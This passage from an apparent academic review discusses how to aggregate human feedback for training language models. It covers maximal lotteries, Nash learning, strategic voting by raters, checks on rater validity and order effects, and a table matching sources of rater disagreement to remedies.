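*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a rule that can assign probabilities to several answers instead of selecting one. A *maximal lottery* sets these probabilities so that no other set would beat it, on average, in majority contests between answers. If one answer beats every other, as A does in the example, the lottery always picks it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it picks each a third of the time.

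Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this result by having it compete against versions of itself. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Gölz and colleagues proved that this method has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average satisfaction when each rater contributes one comparison. If raters' choices follow their preferences closely, the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. In the example, this would presumably mean giving answer A about 60% of the time and B about 40%.

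#### Raters who vote strategically

Under most voting rules, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 raters who prefer A falsely put B last, B drops to 119 Borda points and A wins with 120. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues that uses scores, one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. By entering 0 instead, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median would prevent this, since it stays at 6 either way.

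Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but people who care about how a chatbot handles a political topic might. Their ratings would then be poor evidence of what they prefer, even if their preferences were stable.

### The assumption these proposals share with averaging

All these proposals treat each input as a preference. Ge and colleagues assume that every rater has a complete ranking, determined by that rater's fixed weights on the features. The Nash learning result assumes that each rater has fixed values and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that elicitation often idealizes people as having well-defined and consistent preferences.

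Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. Forty have an opinion, of whom 28 prefer B and 12 prefer A. The other 60 have no opinion and pick whichever answer appears first. If A always appears first, it wins by 72 to 28. With only two options, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery all follow the majority, so they all pick A, even though 70% of the raters with an opinion prefer B.

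If the developer randomizes the order, the 60 raters split about evenly and B wins about 58 to 42. Random answers from people without opinions make the margin smaller but usually don't change the winner. If their answers all lean the same way, they can reverse the result, and no rule for combining votes can detect this from the votes alone.

#### Whether validity comes first

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that validity is "logically prior" to aggregation. A developer has to know that the responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them, and that a rater has stable preferences before modeling that rater. They answer the objection that such checks cost too much by suggesting that developers repeat items for a small subset of the data, though they don't know how small the subset could be.

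A defender of the formative view can reply that a vote counts even if the voter's opinion is unstable. Election officials don't check whether people would vote the same way twice before counting their ballots. Coyne's authority role, in which judgments count because of who the raters are, supports this reply. Coyne doesn't discuss whether the raters' opinions must be stable, but the argument doesn't seem to require it.

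The reply works only under conditions that most feedback doesn't meet. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by them. The InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI selected partly for agreeing with its researchers, were not such a group. Coyne also notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues, since those who lose one vote may win the next. But a minority whose tastes differ from the majority's in the same way on every prompt would keep losing.

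Elections have their own standards of validity. If a confusing ballot leads people to vote for the wrong candidate, the result is unfair even if the count is accurate. Similarly, a vote among raters is valid only if they read both answers, understood the question, and recorded the choice they meant to make. If whichever answer appears first wins, the order of the answers determines the result, and appealing to the raters' authority doesn't justify it. Anyone combining ratings needs to check for these problems, whether they want to hold a vote or measure a lasting preference, but only those measuring a lasting preference also need to check that choices are stable.

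### Matching the method to the disagreement

Raters can disagree because they make errors, read the question differently, hold different values, or have no opinion at all. Developers need to handle each of these causes differently.

| Source of disagreement | Example | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | One rater misremembers who the South African president is | Most raters agree, and the others change their answer after checking | Average more raters, weight them by reliability, drop careless ones |
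| Different readings | "Helpful" means informative to some and supportive to others | Each rater is consistent, and clearer instructions reduce the disagreement | Rewrite or split the question |
| Different values | Two people have firm and opposite tastes in goldfish poems | Each rater is consistent, and clearer instructions make no difference | Choose a voting rule openly, keep the percentages, or train separate models |
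| No opinion | A routine greeting | Scores vary on repeats, and many raters choose "no preference" if they can | Allow ties and abstentions, and leave the item out |

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured one effect of pooling raters' answers to different questions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

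They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This lowered the figure to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The method is useful when nobody recorded which question a rater was answering. A developer who has that record can train a separate model on each question and choose how much weight to give each.

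Developers have the most choices when raters disagree because their values differ. Building separate models for different groups avoids overruling anyone, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that it may divide people unnecessarily, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that personalized models may reinforce people's existing views. A single chatbot can also give several answers to a contested question, or vary its answers in proportion to how common each opinion is.

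With one comparison per rater, general indifference looks exactly like an even split between strong opposing preferences. To tell them apart, the developer has to know which choices came from the same person. According to the survey, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater under certain conditions, but one of those conditions is that preferences are fixed. Repeating pairs and offering a "no preference" option would help show whether they are. Without these checks, an even split over a greeting looks the same as an even split over two poems, although the developer should probably discard the first and keep a record of the second.
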